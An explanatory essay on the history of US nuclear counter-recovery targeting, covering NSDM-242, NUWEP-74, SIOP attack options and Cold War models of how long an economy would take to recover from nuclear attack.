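# Targeting an Adversary's Postwar Recovery in Nuclear War Plans

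## Nuclear war plans and the idea of postwar recovery

Recovery targeting, or counter-recovery targeting, means aiming nuclear weapons at the assets an enemy would need to regain economic and military power after a nuclear war. The United States made it an aim of its war plans in 1974, through President Nixon's directive NSDM-242 and a Pentagon document, NUWEP-74. It had given recovery targeting lower priority by 1980, when President Carter signed PD-59. The idea also bears on the newer question of whether a country that could rebuild very fast with AI and robots would have less to fear from retaliation.

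A retaliatory strike threatens a country with immediate losses, such as people killed and cities and factories burned, and with the loss of its future power relative to other countries ten or thirty years later. The same warheads cause both, and for many purposes the distinction doesn't matter, but a planner choosing targets has to make it. A shell factory matters if the war lasts for months but hardly affects the country's position a decade later, while the reverse may be true of a steelworks. The choice of targets could also affect deterrence, since a government willing to bear one of these losses might still be deterred by the other.

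### From a presidential directive to a list of aim points

GAO's *Strategic Weapons* (1991), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, describes the four steps that turn a few pages of nuclear war policy into a long list of targets. The auditors worked from manuals, briefings and interviews, but did not see the policy documents or the details of the plan, so the report describes the process as Pentagon officials explained it.

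The president signs a broad directive on the use of nuclear weapons, which sets national objectives, calls for a range of attack options and names general categories of target. The secretary of defense then issues more detailed guidance, the Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy (NUWEP), which in 1991 was still fewer than twenty pages long. The secretary uses it to state what planners may assume, what each type of attack is for, and which kinds of industry count as supporting a war. If the secretary wants planners to target an enemy's recovery as well as its ammunition plants, the secretary must say so in this guidance.

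The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officer, expands the guidance to about 250 pages, which specify how many attack options the planners must build, what each option should accomplish and how much damage it must do. A joint targeting staff then writes the plan. From the early 1960s until 2003, this was called the Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP. In 1991, each edition took about 18 months to prepare, and a new one came into force every October.

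The targeting staff began with a Defense Intelligence Agency inventory of installations that might be of military interest. It kept those that fitted the guidance, chose aim points that would cover them, and assigned weapons to the aim points. To judge the result it used a figure called damage expectancy:

damage expectancy = probability of arrival × probability of damage

The probability of arrival combines the chances that a weapon survives until launch, works, and gets through the defenses. The probability of damage depends on factors such as the weapon's yield and accuracy and the target's hardness. A hypothetical warhead with an 80 percent chance of arriving and a 75 percent chance of then doing the required damage has a damage expectancy of 60 percent. The remaining 40 percent is the chance that it does less than the required damage, which, as GAO points out, can mean anything from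 slightly too little to none at all.

Damage expectancy describes damage to installations. Recovery is mainly a question of time, which the measure does not include, so planners cannot use it to estimate how long a steel industry would take to recover.

GAO's *Strategic Weapons* (2012), an update of the earlier work, found the process for developing guidance virtually unchanged, although US Strategic Command had taken over writing the plan. It also found that the plan's structure and target categories had changed significantly.

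### Targets and the vocabulary of deterrence

The target list that GAO reproduced in 1991 from Senate hearings a decade earlier has four classes. The first is nuclear forces, including missile launchers, bomber airfields, submarine bases and weapons stores. The second is other military forces, including barracks, supply depots and ordinary airfields. The third is leadership and control, which covers command posts and key communications facilities. The fourth is industry and the economy, which this report calls urban-industrial targets because so much of it is in or near cities.

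The official list divides that last class into two groups. The first contains ammunition and tank factories, refineries and railway yards, most of which support war in the plain sense of sustaining forces during the fighting. The second contains coal, basic steel, basic aluminum and electric power. GAO classifies both groups as supporting a war, but a country would need the second at least as much for rebuilding, so the label alone does not show what an attack on this class is meant to achieve.

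Strategists classify nuclear attacks by target. A counterforce attack is aimed at military forces, above all nuclear ones. A countervalue attack is aimed at what a society values, usually its cities and industry. The distinction is less clear in practice, since a strike on a bomber base at the edge of a city is a counterforce attack but would also kill a great many civilians.

Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to attack. Defense officials told GAO in 2012 that this works by convincing the adversary that its losses from an American response would outweigh its gains from attacking. That definition doesn't specify which losses would matter most to the adversary. Recovery targeting is based on one possible answer, the loss of its ability to recover after the war.

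Assured destruction is the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker's society even after absorbing a first strike. *In Search of Superiority* (Njolstad 1994), a history of American nuclear policy, uses the term for the period of US strategy from 1964 to 1973.

Damage limitation is any measure that reduces the harm a country suffers from an enemy's nuclear attack. Shelters and missile defenses qualify, and so in principle does rebuilding quickly. American planners in the early 1970s used the term more narrowly. An interagency group that reviewed nuclear policy for Nixon in 1973 observed, in the State Department's *Summary Report of the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169*, that existing policy treated damage limitation only as destroying the enemy's nuclear weapons. The group thought this was unlikely to keep damage low, at least against the Soviet Union.

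### Four things "recovery" can mean

Researchers of nuclear war's aftermath had no single test for whether a country had recovered. At a 1967 symposium, Richard Laurino doubted that one measure could capture a nation's condition after an attack (*Postattack Recovery from Nuclear War*, Office of Civil Defense, 1968). In practice, "recovery" has at least four meanings, and a country can recover in one sense but not another.

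The most basic is survival of the population, which includes surviving the aftermath as well as the blast and fallout. Jack Greene of the Office of Civil Defense told the same symposium that it was futile to save people from an attack only to lose them afterwards to starvation or disease. The number of survivors can also overstate how many people are able to help the country recover. For a hypothetical attack of 3,000 megatons on the United States, Laurino counted about 140 million survivors, but only some 38 million were what he called effective survivors, people able to fill the roles the country would need in the first six months. The rest were injured, sick, homeless, close to their radiation limit, too old or too young, or otherwise out of the labor force.

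Economic viability means producing enough to sustain the survivors. Winter (1963), in *Economic Viability After Thermonuclear War*, a study for the RAND Corporation, asked when the resources left after a war could support the population, maintain the capital stock and meet other urgent national needs. He accepted only a permanent solution, so a country living off stockpiles would not yet be viable. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes such a country as in a race to restore production while survivors use up stocks and wear out tools. If new production catches up with consumption before the stocks run out, the country becomes viable. If it does not, consumption falls to the level of production, which probably depresses production further, and the economy spirals down until it settles at a much lower level.

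Bernard Sobin of the Research Analysis Corporation, another speaker in 1967, used a very low standard of viability. In his model of the postattack economy, people got an adequate diet, protection from exposure and epidemics, and little else; they did not drive to work. By that standard, in two attacks projected for 1975, the surviving farms and factories could have supported almost twice as many people as were left alive, because both attacks killed a larger share of the population than they destroyed of property. An attack that killed fewer people could leave the economy further from viability, since more survivors would need support. Sobin also warned that his model covered only what was technologically feasible, and that problems with money and management could keep actual production well below that level.

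Most people probably take "recovery" to mean a return to prewar output, which requires much more than viability. According to *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a Soviet attack confined to American military targets would cause enormous economic loss but would not put viability in question. Hirshleifer (1965), in *Economic Recovery*, also for RAND, seems to have had this longer horizon in mind. He expected a period of privation but thought the historical record gave no grounds for pessimism about eventual recovery.

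The last meaning of recovery is a return to great-power status, which is measured against other countries. *The Effects of Nuclear War* concludes that after a large attack, the Soviet Union would lose its position of power and influence for the rest of the century. This is a judgment about relative recovery, or how fast one side regains power compared with the other.

The differences are easier to see in an invented country, Corland, which has 100 million people and produces 100 units of output a year, the same as its rival. An attack kills 40 million people and leaves farms and factories that can produce 15 units a year. The survivors need 25 units a year to eat, keep warm and replace what wears out, and the warehouses hold 30 units. The population has survived for now, but the economy is not viable. Corland is using up its stocks by 10 units a year, so it has three years to raise production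 to 25.

If Corland manages this in time, it is viable at a quarter of its former output. Suppose that after fifteen years it is back to its prewar output of 100 units. If the population is still near 60 million, people are better off on average than before the war. But a rival that escaped the war and grew by 4 percent a year now produces 180 units. Corland was that rival's equal before the war and now produces a little over half as much. If the war had instead left the rival stuck at 40 units, Corland would have been the stronger power at 60 units, even though that is well below its own prewar level.

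An order to prevent Corland's "recovery" could therefore mean very different attacks. Keeping Corland below 25 units means mass starvation. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that a failure to reach viability could kill as many Soviet citizens as the attack itself. Keeping Corland behind its rival requires much less destruction, though the amount depends on what happens to the rival.

### What the SIOP aimed at before 1974

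American target lists had included industry from the beginning. From 1949, Njolstad writes, war planners gave the bomber force three missions: Bravo against Soviet nuclear forces, Romeo against armies moving on Western Europe, and Delta against industry they judged crucial to Soviet war-making. Delta was meant to cripple the enemy's capacity to fight, in a war the planners hoped to end with a quick surrender.

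By the time Nixon took office in 1969 the names had changed but the purpose had not changed much. Burr (2005), in *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People*, a collection of declassified documents on the plan, sets out three tasks. (Bravo now meant something else, which can trip up a reader going between the two accounts.)

- Alpha: destroy Soviet and Chinese nuclear forces outside cities, together with the highest military and political control centers.
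- Bravo: destroy conventional forces outside cities.
- Charlie: destroy nuclear forces inside cities, and 70 percent of the urban-industrial sector.

The president could choose among five combinations. The figures are for 1971.

| Attack option | Weapons | Installations |
|---|---|---|
| Preemptive, Alpha | 3,200 | 1,700 |
| Preemptive, Alpha and Bravo | 3,500 | 2,200 |
| Preemptive, Alpha, Bravo and Charlie | 4,200 | 6,500 |
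| Retaliatory, Alpha and Bravo | 3,200 | 2,100 |
| Retaliatory, Alpha, Bravo and Charlie | 4,000 | 6,400 |

Including Charlie in a preemptive strike added 4,300 installations but only 700 weapons. Burr notes that some of the installations stood next to one another, and much of the difference is presumably because one warhead on a city could hit many factories. So most of the weapons went to military targets, although most of the installations were covered by the attacks on cities.

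The plan also had withholds, groups of targets that the president could leave unattacked. He could spare the command centers in Moscow and Beijing so that talks remained possible, or leave out a whole country such as China, Poland or Romania. But he had no small option. Even in 1973, the smallest attack in the plan used 2,500 warheads, according to the State Department text.

The plan also did poorly at its main task. A National Security Council study of January 1972, which Burr summarizes, found that American forces could not destroy a significant part of the Soviet nuclear arsenal and so could not significantly limit damage to the United States. They could, however, damage 70 percent of the war-supporting economic targets in the Soviet Union and China. The industrial part of the plan would therefore work, but it is hard to see what "supporting the war" would mean after both sides had fired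 thousands of warheads.

The 1973 working group found that the policy was inconsistent. The public believed the targets were people and industry, while official statements named no targets. The Pentagon bought weapons to meet a standard of urban-industrial destruction, frequently measured in prompt deaths, but assigned most of them to military targets. Apart from directives on arms talks, Nixon's only formal directive on nuclear policy covered which forces to buy, not how to use them. The war plan's stated objective was to defeat the Soviet Union and end the war on favorable terms. Planners had often judged "favorable" by counting the strategic weapons each side would have left, a count that did not measure how soon the enemy's economy would recover.

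## How the 1974 US guidance made recovery a target

In 1970 Nixon publicly asked whether a president under nuclear attack should have only the option of ordering the mass destruction of enemy civilians, when the mass slaughter of Americans was certain to follow. *Back to the Future* (Payne and Costlow, 2023) traces the later change in policy to this worry about credibility. Once the Soviet Union could destroy American society in reply, a US threat to destroy Soviet society was hard to believe, especially in response to a limited attack or an attack on an ally.

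Officials therefore looked for smaller nuclear options. In doing so, they also had to decide what the United States should do with the rest of its weapons if those options failed to stop the war. Their answer was to target the adversary's postwar recovery as part of the largest attacks in the plan.

### The 1972 draft

In January 1972 the Pentagon set up a panel under John Foster, its director of research and engineering, to review how the United States would use the nuclear weapons it already had. The panel had a draft policy by May. *US Policy for Employment of Nuclear Weapons*, a Pentagon paper of July 1972, summarizes the draft for Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird.

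The panel's first priority was to keep a nuclear war small and end it early, because the panel doubted that attacks on Soviet nuclear forces would do much to protect American cities. If the war grew anyway, the United States would try to end it in a relatively advantageous political, economic and military position by destroying the political structure that controlled the enemy government, the economic and technological resources critical to a rapid recovery, and any remaining forces that could threaten the United States and its allies.

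For the economic part of this aim, the panel said that American attacks should maximize the time the Soviet Union and China would take to recover. The existing policy also called for attacks on industry, but the purpose of those attacks was to end the war on favorable terms.

Nobody yet knew how to choose targets for the new purpose. The July paper lists, among the studies still to be done, an investigation of which targets' destruction would most lengthen recovery, and whether choosing targets more selectively could achieve this with fewer warheads. The question was still open in August 1973, when the director of the Joint Staff told Kissinger that new plans could take up to two years. According to Burr, the director said one difficulty was working out which targets the United States had to destroy to do the most damage.

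The panel also ranked the classes of target in the order they would be assigned weapons. It did this for two cases, one in which the enemy had already damaged American forces on ordinary alert, and one in which the forces were undamaged and fully ready.

| Claim on weapons | Retaliation, after damage to US forces | Preemption, with undamaged US forces |
|---|---|---|
| First | Urban, industrial, political and economic targets | The same |
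| Second | Command, control and communications | Nuclear forces, including missile silos |
| Third | Remaining conventional and nuclear forces, except silos | Command, control and communications |
| Fourth | Missile silos | Conventional forces |

Silos presumably come last in retaliation because many would already be empty.

*HAK Talking Points DOD Strategic Targeting Study Briefing* (1972), a paper written for Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, explains that the ranking governed only which targets got which weapons, not the order in which the United States would strike them. Urban-industrial targets would get the weapons most likely to survive a long war, probably submarine-launched missiles. A president who struck first would probably attack Soviet nuclear forces and hold back the submarine missiles, so that Soviet leaders would have a reason to spare American cities.

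The two papers differ on how much of this was new. According to the Pentagon paper, existing policy already ranked urban-industrial targets first and nuclear forces second, while Kissinger's paper gives the opposite order. If the Pentagon paper is right, the panel changed the purpose of attacking industry more than its priority among targets.

### The working group's case for the change

In February 1973, Nixon ordered a wider review of strategic, theater and tactical nuclear forces through the National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 169* (NSSM 169). Foster chaired the interagency working group that carried out the review, so "Foster Panel" can mean either this group or the Pentagon panel of 1972.

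The working group kept the threat of large-scale retaliation but proposed aiming it at targets critical to the enemy's postwar power and recovery. It gave three reasons in the report, which the State Department has since published.

One argument for the new threat was that it would reach what the group saw as the main power blocs in the Soviet Union and China. The political regime would lose its means of control, the technocrats their industry, and the military its forces. This assumes that these people valued such things more than their fellow citizens' lives, which the group didn't claim to know. It wrote that nobody was certain, or even highly confident, of what would deter Moscow or Beijing. It believed only that the new threat would deter at least as well as the old one.

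The group put more weight on denying the enemy any gain from attacking. A government might accept terrible losses if it expected to emerge from the war stronger than its rival, but it would see nothing to gain if it expected to spend decades rebuilding while others moved ahead. This argument applies best to a government that would start a war to improve its postwar position. It applies much less to one that attacks because it believes it is about to be attacked, since that government is trying to avoid a loss.

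The group also wanted the declared threat to match the actual plan. It thought the United States would want to destroy recovery targets in an all-out war anyway, because doing so would improve the American position afterwards. The same threat would help to deter a war and, if a limited war began, to discourage the enemy from going further. The United States would hold back from these targets during a limited war and attack them only if deterrence failed.

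Some of those involved doubted that the results of a major attack would really differ from those of the old plan. Soviet and Chinese city dwellers lived among the targets on the new list, so attacking those targets would unavoidably kill a great many of them. It was also unclear how other governments would see the change. The group discussed these objections at greater length when it considered deterrence (its Issue 2) and likely Soviet reactions (Issue 3), but the State Department left that discussion out of the published volume.

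The group also worried that "recovery" could justify almost any weapon. Enemy troops could keep order at home after a war and seize supplies abroad, so one could argue that armies, and even nuclear forces, were critical to recovery. The group warned that advocates of new weapons might use this argument to demand more of them. The 1972 panel, by contrast, had hoped that careful targeting might require fewer warheads.

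### From NSDM-242 to NUWEP-74

Kissinger sent Nixon a draft directive on January 7, 1974, and Nixon signed it as NSDM-242 ten days later. In his covering memorandum, which Burr quotes, Kissinger contrasted the "wholesale destruction" of Soviet forces, people and industry with the new aim of "inhibiting the early return of the Soviet Union to major power status." Recovery in this sense meant becoming a major power again, a much higher standard than feeding the survivors.

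James Schlesinger, who was by then secretary of defense, turned the directive into instructions for planners in April. The text of NUWEP-74 is the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Policy Guidance for the Employment of Nuclear Weapons* (1974). Its aim for a general war, one in which attempts to control escalation had failed, was to maximize the political, economic and military power of the United States relative to the enemy after the war, so that the enemy could not dominate it. Schlesinger listed three means to this end:

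- destroying the resources critical to the enemy's postwar power, influence and recovery;
- limiting damage to the United States and its allies by attacking enemy forces;
- keeping a strategic force in reserve, for protection and coercion after the war.

This is an aim of relative recovery, and it can rank outcomes differently from the aim of delaying the enemy's recovery as long as possible. Suppose two rivals each produce 100 units of output before a war. In the first outcome, both are left with 30. In the second, the United States is left with 60 and its enemy with 50. The first sets the enemy back more, but the second leaves the United States relatively stronger, with 1.2 times the enemy's output. In a third outcome, the United States has 20 units and the enemy 10. This is the best of the three by the same ratio, although Americans are much poorer than in the other two. Under a purely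 relative aim, further destruction can therefore count as an improvement even when it does nothing for one's own recovery.

Schlesinger set four objectives for the largest attacks:

1. Destroy selected economic and military resources critical to the enemy's recovery, however the war began. The damage had to be enough to reduce the enemy's economic power decisively and to "prolong markedly" its recovery.
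2. Destroy the political leadership and military command as far as necessary or practicable, so that they could neither wage war effectively nor control the country.
3. Destroy or neutralize enemy nuclear forces, to limit damage and to leave the enemy fewer weapons for coercion.
4. Destroy or neutralize conventional forces, partly to stop the enemy from obtaining resources abroad.

The second and fourth objectives also served the first. An enemy with many surviving factories might still recover slowly if no government could organize the work, and an army could make up for lost factories by seizing another country's.

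Schlesinger kept the panel's two cases when he told planners how to divide their weapons. In each case, they had to assign enough weapons to meet one objective, then spread the rest over the other three with decreasing emphasis. The order appears to follow the 1972 draft, with economic recovery first in both cases and missile silos low on the list in the case where the enemy struck first.

The objectives shaped four major attack options, two against the Soviet Union and its allies and two against China and its allies. In each pair, one option covered military targets, and the other added the industrial, political and economic resources needed for recovery. The president could therefore order a very large attack without trying to prevent recovery. One of the smaller options also targeted recovery, covering China's nuclear forces and the means of rebuilding them, such as weapons plants, laboratories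 and test sites.

### What counted as preventing recovery

For the industrial, political and economic base, Schlesinger gave planners four minimum criteria:

- moderate damage to facilities making up about 70 percent of each country's war-supporting economic base;
- at least one weapon on an industrial facility in each of the top 250 urban areas in the Soviet Union and the top 125 in China, ranked by economic worth;
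- at least one weapon on each major center of government;
- neutralization of other targets critical to recovery, including military ones.

The 70 percent figure had already appeared in Task Charlie of the old plan. The planners seem to have simply reused that standard for the new purpose of prolonging recovery, though they may have had good reason to think it was the right amount for that too.

The criterion also does not distinguish between industry that sustains a war and industry needed to rebuild after one. Suppose that 70 percent of Corland's war-supporting base by value is arms factories, and the other 30 percent is power stations and steelworks. A planner could meet the 70 percent criterion by moderately damaging every arms factory, leaving all the power stations and steelworks intact. The planner could also meet it by moderately damaging every power station and steelworks and somewhat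 more than half of the arms factories, which would presumably delay rebuilding far more.

Like damage expectancy, the figure contains no measure of time. The first objective calls for markedly prolonging recovery, but the criteria don't define "markedly."

The second criterion is harder to explain as a way of attacking recovery and makes more sense as a way of ensuring that no important city escaped. It spread at least 375 weapons over the two countries' leading urban areas, less than a tenth of the 4,000 or so in the full retaliatory attack of 1971. Any industrial facility in those areas could serve as the target. A planner who wanted to delay recovery with as few warheads as possible might instead put several on one group of plants that the whole economy relied on and none on a city full of textile mills.

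All four criteria concern damage to the enemy, and none compares its likely recovery with that of the United States, although that comparison was the stated aim. The criteria could stand in for relative recovery only if planners assumed that more damage to the enemy always improved the American position. That assumption is reasonable in most cases, but planners can't use it to determine how much damage is enough.

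### The reserve force and the withheld cities

The reserve was the part of the guidance most directly concerned with the period after the war. The Joint Chiefs had proposed a "swing force" in 1972, and the 1973 working group adopted it. It would contain some missiles and bombers of each main type, and only the president and the secretary of defense, or their successors, could release it. It was meant to stop an enemy from using its last nuclear weapons to dictate terms to a country that had fired all its own, and to provide extra weapons for limited attacks.

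Schlesinger allowed planners to include reserve weapons in the large attack options, but the plan had to meet its objectives without them. Keeping a reserve makes sense if the aim is relative power, because a badly damaged country that still has nuclear weapons is in a far stronger position than one with the same output and none. The winner might also use a reserve to threaten whatever the loser rebuilt, which would be one meaning of "coercion after the war," although the guidance doesn't state this explicitly.

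A withhold spared targets, unlike the reserve, which held back weapons. Schlesinger distinguished between targets that planners had to leave out of an option in advance and targets that the president could choose to spare at the time of an attack. The most important category of withhold was urban, which covered targets in or near any major urban area of at least 100,000 people.

Planners used a test based on housing to decide whether a target was too near a city. A target counted as urban if attacking it, alone or together with other targets, would cause moderate damage to at least 10 percent of the city's residential floor space. An airfield outside a city of 200,000 would not count as urban if the strike damaged 9 percent of the housing, even though some 18,000 people might live in the damaged homes. The test did not cover people killed by fallout whose homes were undamaged. Planners could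 depart from the rule in exceptional cases, if following it would badly undermine the attack's objectives.

This withhold conflicted with an attack on recovery, because a president could not spare every target in the large cities and also put a weapon on industry in the top 250 urban areas where the two lists overlapped, as they must have for most of the largest cities. Schlesinger therefore offered the urban withhold only with the two major options against military targets, and not with the two that added recovery targets. In those two, the president could spare whole countries but not cities as a class.

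The cities were therefore to be held hostage first, and attacked to hinder recovery only if that failed. This required the weapons assigned to the cities, and the communications needed to fire them, to survive a nuclear war that might go on for some time. The planners called this trans-attack stability. But waiting would also give the enemy time to move people, and perhaps some equipment and stocks, out of the cities.

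### The 1975 target study

Nixon's directive also called for an analysis of which targets were critical to Soviet and Chinese postwar power. The results are in the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *NSDM 242 Targeting Study* (1975), a package that officials drafted that January for President Gerald Ford. The analysts used information from the Joint Chiefs and the Defense Intelligence Agency.

The analysts found no clear line between critical and other targets. Targets varied in importance, so deciding how many to attack left considerable room for judgment. The United States could usefully add targets if it had weapons to spare, or it could reduce its forces, attack fewer targets and still meet the objective. Because the objective had no definite threshold, it was a poor guide to how large the arsenal should be. The analysts warned against treating the list as a minimum requirement for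 buying weapons or negotiating arms control agreements.

The study projected a different mix of targets but no material change in the total number of aim points. It also assessed current or near-term forces as sufficient, within the limits on missiles and bombers that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to at Vladivostok.

When the Pentagon released the study in 2011, reviewers removed the description of how the target structure had changed and the numbers of Soviet and Chinese installations that the analysts considered important enough to attack. Without these, outsiders cannot tell whether the new target list shifted toward power, steel and other things needed for rebuilding, or stayed close to the old one. The first war plan based on the new guidance, SIOP-5, took effect in early 1976.

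### Whether this was still city targeting

Payne and Costlow consider the change substantial. They say Foster and his colleagues replaced a declared threat against Russian society with a threat against what Soviet leaders valued, including military power, political control and the ability to recover. Burr is skeptical and remarks that if there was a meaningful difference between destroying people and destroying economic or political structures, Kissinger did not explain it.

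The guidance changed what planners were trying to hit. Schlesinger wrote that he did not intend to target civilians as such, and he excluded housing from the list of objective targets. According to the 1975 study, earlier plans had targeted the urban labor force to some extent. The study also suggested that publicizing the exclusion could clarify the record and "reduce the moral onus" on American nuclear doctrine.

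They conceded in the next sentence that people lived so close to the political, economic and military targets that substantial fatalities would still result unless the Soviets or Chinese evacuated their cities. Schlesinger's text contains a similar warning about damage to homes and people. The method of calculating damage probably also understated the harm. Burr points out that planners based their damage criteria on blast and left out fire, a routine effect of nuclear explosions in cities. A strike could therefore burn more of a city than planners counted as damaged.

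The distinction between targeting industry and targeting people would matter most if a Soviet city had been evacuated. An attack on its factories could still succeed, while an attack meant to kill its residents would have to be aimed at the places they had gone. The distinction might also matter where a planner could choose between a plant in a city center and an equally important one in open country. But none of the four criteria included a preference for the plant in open country, and one required a weapon on industry in each leading urban area. For people who stayed at home, the effects would have been those of city targeting, whatever the purpose.

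Leaving people out of a plan to prevent recovery was also odd, because a country needs engineers and electricians to rebuild at least as much as it needs machine tools, and they are harder to replace quickly. An unrestrained version of recovery targeting would have included them as targets. Schlesinger ruled that out, but the deaths his planners expected would still have delayed recovery, which would have served the plan's purpose even though killing people was not an official aim.

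US officials' public threats came to match the actual war plan only slowly. Schlesinger's public explanation, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Schlesinger’s Limited Nuclear Options*, stressed selective options that would remove any temptation for an adversary to consider a nuclear attack. His successor, Donald Rumsfeld, publicly stated the aim of targeting an adversary's recovery in the Pentagon's annual report for fiscal 1978.

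## How long an economy takes to recover from nuclear attack

To carry out an order to prolong an enemy's recovery, planners need to know roughly how long the enemy would take to recover from one attack, how much longer from another, and which extra targets would add the most years. Damage expectancy does not measure any of this. No large industrial country has been through such an attack, so the estimate has to come from a model, meaning a set of assumptions about how surviving people, plants and stocks would generate new production.

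American officials apparently still had no adequate model of recovery five years after Schlesinger issued NUWEP-74. An appendix to *The Effects of Nuclear War* summarizes the estimates of nuclear attacks that the Pentagon, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the intelligence agencies considered valid in 1979. The analysts thought survival and recovery would be a more meaningful way to judge an attack than direct damage. They conceded, however, that questions about postwar power and recovery had "not even been properly formulated for analysis," and the agencies counted deaths and damage instead.

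Civil defense researchers had studied the subject more, because they wanted to know whether the United States itself could recover. *Recovery from Nuclear Attack* (Greene, Stokley and Christian, 1979) reports that the Defense Civil Preparedness Agency and its predecessor spent more than $17 million on such research between 1963 and 1973, and that the agency's library held 369 of the resulting reports. Most recovery models therefore describe the American economy, though a planner could ask the same questions about an enemy's.

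### The arithmetic of regrowth

The simplest model needs only two numbers. Let s be the share of prewar output that survives and g the rate at which output grows each year afterwards. After T years, output is s(1 + g)^T times its prewar level. The economy has regained that level when this equals 1, which gives

T = ln(1/s) / ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table gives the recovery time in years for two levels of damage.

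| Growth per year | 30 percent of output survives | 15 percent survives |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 41 | 64 |
| 10 percent | 12.6 | 19.9 |
| 100 percent (output doubles) | 1.7 | 2.7 |

The growth rate after an attack affects recovery time more than the initial damage does. Halving the surviving output adds 23 years to recovery at 3 percent annual growth, about 7 years at 10 percent, and one year if output doubles annually. That last rate matters mainly for the later question of robot-driven growth. An economy growing at 10 percent a year would take 41 years to regain its prewar level only if the attack left it with about 2 percent of its output. A planner who wants to delay recovery by decades should therefore care at least as much about slowing the enemy's growth as about destroying more output in the initial attack.

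The formula measures recovery against a country's own past, but the aim of NUWEP-74 was relative power. If a rival escapes damage and grows at rate r, the time needed to regain the old ratio between the two economies is

T = ln(1/s) / ln((1 + g)/(1 + r))

A country left with 30 percent of its output and growing at 10 percent a year regains its prewar output in 12.6 years, but takes about 21 years to regain its prewar ratio to a rival growing at 4 percent. If it grows at 3 percent, it never regains that ratio. If the war has also cut the rival to 60 percent of its former output, the country growing at 10 percent regains the ratio in about 12 years. So a planner working to the stated aim needed to forecast American growth as well as Soviet growth.

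### From damaged factories to lost output

Putting numbers into the formula is difficult because war plans set goals for damage to facilities, not for lost output. The 70 percent criterion in NUWEP-74 does not mean that s is 0.3, because it covered the war-supporting part of the economy and called for moderate damage, some of which the enemy could presumably repair. Similarly, the agencies' calculations in *The Effects of Nuclear War* set damage at 70 to 90 percent of the manufacturing value of the economic targets attacked, not of the whole country's manufacturing. If those targets made up half of a country's manufacturing, 80 percent damage to them would directly affect 40 percent of its manufacturing.

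The share of output lost can also exceed the share of facilities damaged. An undamaged fertilizer plant makes nothing if its gas supply has stopped. But a factory that was running below capacity might add shifts and make up part of what its neighbors have lost. Lost output depends on which plants survive and whether they can supply one another, and the percentage of facilities damaged doesn't measure either.

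Growth also might not begin at once. *The Effects of Nuclear War* predicts that after a large American attack, Soviet production would fall before it rose. Factories would use up their stored supplies and then close until deliveries resumed, while transport would dwindle for lack of fuel. If output is 30 percent of the prewar level just after the attack, slips to 20 percent over the next two years, and then grows at 10 percent a year, recovery takes about 19 years. It would take 12.6 years if growth began immediately from the same 30 percent.

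### Models that recover

The growth rate in the formula is also an assumption, and the more elaborate models were largely attempts to replace it with a calculation. The early ones dealt with what was physically possible. Winter studied how surviving resources and technology would limit production, but did not predict what would actually happen. He made only tentative judgments about how large an attack would make viability unlikely without prior preparations. Hirshleifer, who was hopeful about eventual recovery, compared the resources left after an attack with the survivors' needs and considered whether the survivors would use those resources successfully. Neither RAND study gives a date for recovery.

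Other researchers simply counted the workers and factories that would survive an attack. *Studies of Postdisaster Economic Recovery* (Hill, 1987), a survey for the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), describes several such counts, most of them encouraging. In 1966, Hanunian examined eight hypothetical attacks and thought the prospects for recovery were generally favorable. But Hill points out that such counts cannot establish that anyone would manage to bring the surviving workers and factories together.

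Input-output models use a table showing how much of every other industry's product each industry needs to make one unit of its own. With the table and a list of surviving plants, a modeler can work out what mix of goods the economy could still produce and which industry would run short first. These models also gave mostly favorable results. Hill cites a 1967 study by Bickley, Crane and Pearsall in which one hypothetical attack killed 90 million Americans and destroyed between 34 and 41 percent of the capital stock. They concluded that the survivors could live about as well as Americans had in the late 1950s. In Bull's 1973 model, only about a third of industrial capacity survived, but the economy could still make the essentials for survival during the first 90 days.

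In the same year Dresch and Baum, of the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), published a study for the US Army of how both superpowers might recover. They used a 15-sector input-output model to test attacks of 250 to 1,250 megatons on the United States. *Nuclear Crash* (Sastry, Romm and Tsipis 1987) puts these attacks at 4 to 20 percent of the Soviet arsenal and reports that the economy recovered completely within 15 years in every case. Hill reports a faster recovery, with output returning to its prewar level within a decade after the heavier attacks. The two accounts may refer to different runs, since Dresch and Baum varied the amount of postwar investment.

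They made four assumptions that largely settle the answer:

- Two dollars of investment add one dollar to yearly output.
- Destroyed capital takes two years to replace.
- After those two years the economy grows steadily, because firm government control prevents the usual economic disturbances.
- Transport never becomes a bottleneck.

Dresch and Baum acknowledged that they had built steady recovery into the model, and they called their results upper limits that would prove too optimistic in a real case. Sastry and colleagues still question whether tight government control would prevent disturbances, since many experts blame it for causing them, but this is more of a debating point. They also doubt that a government could exercise such control after a 1,250-megaton attack. Their best objection is that a model that rules out collapse cannot be used to find out whether an economy would collapse.

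### Why the models recover so fast

Kennedy and Lewis's chapter in Ball and Richelson's *Strategic Nuclear Targeting* (1986) is titled "On Keeping Them Down; or, Why Do Recovery Models Recover So Fast?" The question matters to planners because a model in which every economy recovers gives little guidance on which targets would prevent recovery.

A simple model gives part of the answer. In Corland, the invented country with 60 million survivors, people need 25 units of output a year to live and to replace what wears out. Suppose this time that the attack leaves farms and factories able to produce 30 units, so Corland has 5 units to invest. If 2 units of investment add 1 unit to yearly output, as Dresch and Baum assumed, output next year is 32.5 units and the surplus is 7.5. The surplus keeps growing by half every year, and Corland is back to 100 units in under seven years.

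In this model, a heavier attack barely lengthens recovery over a wide range, as long as Corland still has a surplus. If Corland can produce only 26 units, its surplus starts at 1 unit instead of 5, but it still recovers in less than eleven years. At 24 units it has no surplus, and its economy shrinks unless it can raise production before its stocks run out.

The speed comes from assuming that Corland invests every unit it can spare each year in the right plants. With the same damage, recovery from 30 units takes about 12 years if the survivors consume half the surplus, and about 23 if poor coordination also doubles the investment needed for each extra unit of output.

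Real input-output models have many sectors, but the extra detail removes only some of the optimism. Hill notes that the models' tables describe peacetime production, treat everything within a sector as interchangeable, and ignore geography. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a single sector for metals. If an attack destroys all steel production but spares the aluminum plants, every industry in the model still receives part of its usual supply of "metal," even though aluminum is unsuitable for locomotive shafts.

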